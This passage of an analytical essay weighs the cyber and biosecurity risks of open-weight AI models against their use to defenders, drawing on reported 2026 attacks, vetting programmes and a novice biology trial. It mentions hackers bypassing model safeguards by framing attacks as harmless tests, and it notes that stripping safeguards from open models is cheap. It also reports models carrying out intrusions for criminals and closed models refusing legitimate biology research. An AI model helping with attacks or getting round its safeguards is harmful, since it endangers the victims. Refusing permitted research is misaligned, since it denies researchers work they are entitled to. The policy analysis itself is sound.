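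The repair then went wrong much as Epoch's experiment would suggest. The foundation gave website owners 18 hours' notice of the patch so they could prepare to install it. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that somebody accidentally released a video of the flaw, which was enough for others to work out how to exploit it. A security company then published its version of the fix six hours early, giving attackers more to examine. Several governments took websites offline while they waited. Volunteers did much of the patching, and the official patch didn't cover older versions of PHP.

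Some attackers started even earlier. Amazon reported exploitation from 17 October, four days before the disclosure, according to *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026). UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) adds that the network company Cloudflare saw attempts by thousands of users ten hours before the official announcement. The attempts later reached millions, but that count doesn't show how many succeeded, and patched servers would have resisted them. Attackers could have learned of the flaw from a leak, found it with a closed or open model, or found it unaided. Defenders, at least, found it with closed models, so closing every open-weight project would not have prevented the October emergency.

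Some of the month's flaws came to light because more people were looking. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws, and apparently found many of them with Claude. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) describes an Epoch AI chart of serious flaws reported by some of the biggest technology providers and open-source projects. A few years ago they might have reported a couple of dozen critical flaws in a month, and now they typically report 600. Each report gives defenders a chance to repair a flaw, but once the repair is published, they again have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

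### Which attacks involved open models

Of the October attacks, the campaign against Latin American banks and other financial institutions has the clearest reported link to a maker of open-weight models. Mother Jones, citing The Information, reports that hackers largely automated it with help from models made by Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. Moonshot releases the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them as a service. The hackers apparently got round some safeguards by presenting the work to the models as a harmless test. People with a private copy of a model can simply remove its safeguards, so the use of this trick suggests that the hackers did at least some of the work through ordinary hosted services.

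There is less evidence about the other attacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* doesn't name the model used in the break-ins at more than 100 companies, which Reuters reported on 19 October, or in the ARTEX campaign, which Microsoft announced two days later. Its account of the supermarket attack includes much speculation about AI but no public confirmation that AI was used. Researchers at the security firm Claroty built working exploits against the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes with about $6 of AI use, which shows that someone could have carried out the attack cheaply with AI but isn't evidence that anyone did.

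At least one attack could not have involved GLM-5.3. Attackers altered files on the update servers of AOMEI, which makes backup software, between April and July, before Z.ai released the model's weights. People online grouped the attack with Black October because the news arrived at about the same time. The attack took months to become public, so break-ins from September and October may not come to light until next year.

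The public record probably understates attackers' use of private open models. Without a developer's logs, investigators have to infer the model from whatever remains on the victim's machines. In a hypothetical example, if criminals carried out 50 attacks with closed models and 50 with private open ones, and investigators identified the model in 60% of the closed cases and 10% of the open ones, the record would show 30 attacks with closed models and 5 with open ones.

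So the shortage of confirmed cases does little to support either advocates or critics of open release. Attacks using open-weight models would be hard to trace, but critics can't attribute unexplained attacks to those models for that reason alone.

### Attackers who use closed models

The attackers in the Latin American campaign used closed models from Anthropic and SpaceXSI, which weakens the premise that developers of closed models screen attackers out. Uren's hacker also relied on closed models. Saxe points to two earlier reports by Anthropic, one on "vibe-hacking", in which a criminal let Claude carry out much of an attack, and the other on what Anthropic called the first espionage campaign run largely by AI.

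Vetting doesn't necessarily keep such people out. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes Max Justicz, a robotics entrepreneur who hunts for bugs as a hobby. Justicz says he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. He had GPT-5.6 Sol examine code in which he had once found a flaw, and within two hours it found another that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported the new flaw, the maintainers patched it, and there is no known sign that anyone exploited it.

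This story is encouraging for the critics because a hobbyist with no security team got a strong closed model and used it to protect a great many servers. It is also uncomfortable for them, because a criminal with a stolen licence might have passed the same check. Justicz thinks OpenAI has recently made Blue less useful for finding flaws. If so, the company is accepting less defensive work in return for less risk, and the defenders who lose out have another reason to want an open model.

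In the earlier model of attackers' gains, *b* was the share of attackers' tasks that closed models will do despite screening. With *b* at 0.2 for opportunists, a new open model was worth 53.6 to all attackers together. If *b* for opportunists is 0.6 instead, the total falls to 29.6. Open release then adds much less harm, but only because closed models already cause more.

A closed developer can still act after its screening fails, but how much this helps depends on how quickly it acts. The hacker Uren describes carried on after the models had flagged him repeatedly, so the monitoring did little to protect his victims. The critics would have a stronger case if they argued that closed access makes attackers easier to catch. Developers could support that claim by publishing how many break-ins they stop before any damage is done.

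### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, argued a few weeks before Black October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought this would accelerate existing trouble rather than bring a new level of risk. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he judged had crossed the Mythos threshold. Its weights had been public for over a month, with little public sign that much had changed. He was answering people such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

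On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) partly took this back. He largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and stressed that he isn't a cyber expert. He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to those who had described a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe. He didn't accept that Epoch's Firefox result proved him wrong, because a hacker with a working exploit still has to get people to visit the malicious page. Anthropic, in its study of patches, also says that attackers need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but that building the exploit used to be the hardest step.

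I think the comparison with GLM-5.3 is weaker than Lambert allows. Criminals got GLM-5.3 after Glasswing's partners had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws, whereas an open Mythos in April would have arrived before any of that work. If September was quiet, the defenders' head start may be one reason. It can't be the whole reason, because maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reported to them in the early months. A month is also a short time to judge by, given how long the AOMEI intruders went unreported.

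Sceptics had raised a similar doubt about the original alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. But OpenAI controlled GPT-5.5 and ran it with filters, so its release is weak evidence of what happens when anyone can run an equally capable model without filters.

In August, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that criminals would do some billions of dollars of damage with open models, and that governments would then panic and ban them. He doesn't expect the internet to collapse, because he thinks governments will act long before that. He would campaign in advance only against dangers whose first visible harm comes too late to respond, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, and he doesn't count ordinary hacking among them.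 He is neutral on open weights for now. He would be shocked if defenders with open models prevented even a small disaster, but he thinks the potential benefits justify letting them try.

Lambert and Alexander both expect limited harm, but Alexander expects it because he thinks governments will step in. An American ban might stop some developers from releasing the next open model, but it wouldn't bind Z.ai or take GLM-5.3 away from criminals. The Center for AI Safety reports that the Department of Homeland Security took a narrower step, banning DeepSeek's models in most government systems.

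Alexander's forecast also depends on the public knowing which kind of model attackers mainly relied on. If attackers keep mixing open and closed models, as they did in Latin America, or leave no sign of which they used, a government could restrict open weights after an attack that relied mostly on a closed service, or leave them unrestricted after one that relied mostly on a private copy of an open model.

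## Biological defence

Waiting to restrict open models until they do visible harm is riskier in biology than in computing, because a contagious disease keeps spreading while governments decide what to do. Biological defenders also do different work from incident responders and software maintainers, so evidence that open weights help with cyber defence may not apply to them.

### Fast attack, slow defence

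In his July reply for Anthropic, Amodei worried that sufficiently capable models could let people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, attackers and defenders wouldn't benefit equally from the same model.

Amodei had given fuller reasons in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*. A pathogen spreads by itself, but people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations, so much of the damage would come before any response. He is more hopeful about cyber defence, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill and defenders might keep up if they invest enough.

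He also worries that a good enough model could give people who want to kill the skill to carry out a biological attack. Today that skill belongs mostly to highly trained people with careers to lose and no wish to kill anyone. The objection he takes most seriously is that would-be killers may not choose disease, because it takes months of patience, might infect the attacker and is hard to aim. He thinks this is weak protection, because the attack only has to happen once.

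Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, is more reassured by the history of past attacks. Among the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism, the median death toll is zero. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective long before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would alarm governments before a large one happened. He admits that attacks are so rare that none might happen between those two points. Even if a small attack did serve as a warning, the model weights used in it would remain in circulation.

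### What models did for novices

Amodei wrote that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence from a trial that summer. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

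Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

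They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, more than a doubling. It includes the lower of Amodei's two figures but not the higher, though Anthropic may well have measured different tasks.

The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. RAND, a research organisation, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, later analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent wrong advice (listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*). This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only thing holding novices back. If newer models make fewer such mistakes, they may help more than the mid-2025 models did. In August 2026 Anthropic judged,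 from its own assessments, that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor.

All the models in the trial were closed, but without classifiers they gave novices roughly as much help as an unfiltered open model of the same ability would have. The trial did not measure the benefit to defenders, which may be greater. A trained vaccine researcher can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has appeared to help trained scientists more than it helped their participants. If so, the same model could help a professional defender more than an amateur attacker, and Amodei leaves this advantage out of his argument.

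### Where a model would help defenders

Whether that advantage matters depends on what slows defenders down.

| Job | Main bottleneck | Would having the weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Getting every supplier to screen | Yes, if orders are confidential |
| Detecting outbreaks | Collecting and testing samples | Yes, where there is no connection |
| Designing vaccines and treatments | Laboratory tests and clinical trials | Yes, for adapting specialised models |
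| Making and delivering them | Factories, staff and public cooperation | Very little |

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that proper screening should have stopped. When he wrote, no US federal rule required suppliers to screen, and a better model wouldn't have created one. The US government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Homeland Security Newswire, citing *Science*, reports "tempered praise" for them from biosecurity experts. Models can still improve screening. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* lists "biodefense screening" among the strengths of the closed model it describes, so suppliers with access to that model may not need open weights unless they want to keep customers' designs in-house.

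Time gained in detecting an outbreak can be extremely valuable. If cases double every *d* days, finding the outbreak Δ days sooner reduces the number of cases at that point by a factor of

$$2^{\Delta/d}$$

If cases double every week, an outbreak detected two weeks earlier has a quarter as many cases at detection. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, which would suit a remote clinic. But a model can run locally without having open weights, and the clinic also needs someone to take samples.

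Closed models are already good at some of the design work for treatments. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a 24-hour test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, up from 79.1% for its predecessor. Testing the designs is the slow part. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that checking results is more complex and expensive in the life sciences than in mathematics. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, says in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* that the final test will remain laboratory work for a while. Business Today's *AI driven drug discovery race* says the bottleneck has moved from computation to experiments.

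A simple sum shows how much this limits the benefit of a better model. The time from identifying a pathogen to protecting people is

$$T = t_{\text{design}} + t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{make}} + t_{\text{deliver}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these stages take 20, 150, 100 and 200 days. A model that makes design ten times faster saves 18 of the 470 days, less than 4%. Cutting the time to deliver doses by 20% saves 40 days. This calculation understates the model's value a little, because most drugs fail in trials, and a better first design might avoid an entire failed attempt.

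It also covers only the response to an attack. Amodei lists defences that people could develop beforehand, including better protective equipment and ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air. Researchers could spend years using a model to improve these defences before anyone needed them. He also accepts that new technology might eventually shift the balance towards defence.

### Refusals and vetting in the life sciences

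Closed models have refused a far wider range of requests from biologists than from security staff. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. An update on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, which mainly helped people with health and classroom questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Such blocking lowers *a* in the earlier formula for the benefit of open weights, where *a* is the share of defenders' tasks that closed models will do.

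Anthropic has good reason to be cautious. Producing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that the information used to make a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists or state-backed groups from doing potentially dangerous research. Anthropic didn't name them, partly to avoid jeopardising legitimate work, so it evidently couldn't rule out that some were legitimate researchers. All of them could have continued their research with private copies of an open model.

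Trusted access came later for biologists than for cyber defenders. On 27 August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme the company was building with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default, which may trouble a laboratory with patients' records or an unpublished vaccine design. The company is preparing a system that would run safety checks on data stored by the customer, so that Anthropic wouldn't have to keep any.

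OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research to organisations but not individuals. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, approved organisations can use its mainline models for work including vaccines, diagnostics, public health and biosecurity. Researchers who need its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, have to apply separately. An approved organisation must put someone in charge of insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its own discretion. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, but it offers a less restricted service only to select institutions with service agreements.

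Universities, drug companies and national health agencies can meet these conditions more easily than a volunteer software maintainer could, because most already have biosafety staff and someone who can sign a contract. A small public health laboratory in a poor country may have neither the staff nor a service agreement with an American company, although it may be the first to see an outbreak. An open model could be the only capable model available to it.

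### Open biology models and managed access

The open models most useful to biological defenders may be specialised tools much smaller than a frontier model. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs produced viruses that killed their bacterial targets. Such viruses might eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. A laboratory that has the weights can adapt such a model to its own data, much as Cisco adapted small open models to search for software flaws.

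The same newspaper warns that a fairly lightweight model, trained further on good biological data, could also design toxins. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. This makes the model safer to publish but less useful for designing vaccines against human viruses.

Managed access is the main alternative to publishing the weights of such tools. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to work with the lab and to offer trusted access to its Gemini models and specialised science models. A 2025 letter in *Nature Biotechnology*, which Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* cites, calls for developers to build safeguards into biological design tools from the start.

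Built-in safeguards probably would not survive open release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team found that several open-weight models were "quite comparable" to frontier models in biology and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She doesn't know whether anyone will manage to build tamper-resistant safeguards. Even with its safeguards intact, GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested. A vaccine researcher whom Fable 5 refuses to help can therefore already try an open model, and so can an attacker.

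Guerra also points out that information is only one small step towards an attack, because the attacker still has to obtain materials and build, test and release a weapon. RAND therefore proposes four layers of defence: managing access to information, keeping materials such as synthetic DNA from bad actors, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly and tracing those responsible. Open weights undermine the first layer most directly, but DNA suppliers can still screen orders whichever kind of model a customer has used.

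### How biology differs from cyber defence

Far fewer defenders can act on a model's advice in biology than in cybersecurity. An amateur who designs a promising vaccine at home can't test or manufacture it. Developers could therefore probably vet most of the world's serious vaccine laboratories much more easily than everyone who needs advanced cyber tools, provided that they include laboratories outside rich countries. But because there are so few laboratories, each wrongful refusal also does more harm.

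Repair is also much slower than in software. A lag of four to seven months gives a software company time to fix many flaws, but it may not cover even the trials of a new vaccine. In Commey's formula for a head start, defenders with a six-month window have a 32% chance of finishing in time if they need one year on average to deploy their protection, and a 12% chance if they need three. His rates are not based on biological data, but a longer repair time lowers the chance of success whatever the rates are. Biological defenders would therefore need a head start of years to do what software defenders can do in months, unless they had begun preparing long before.

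Biology also has no equivalent of a software update. A vaccine maker has to produce every dose, and health workers have to deliver it to people who may refuse it. The nearest equivalent is protection already in place when an attack begins, such as air disinfection in schools and hospitals, which their managers can install without using an AI model.
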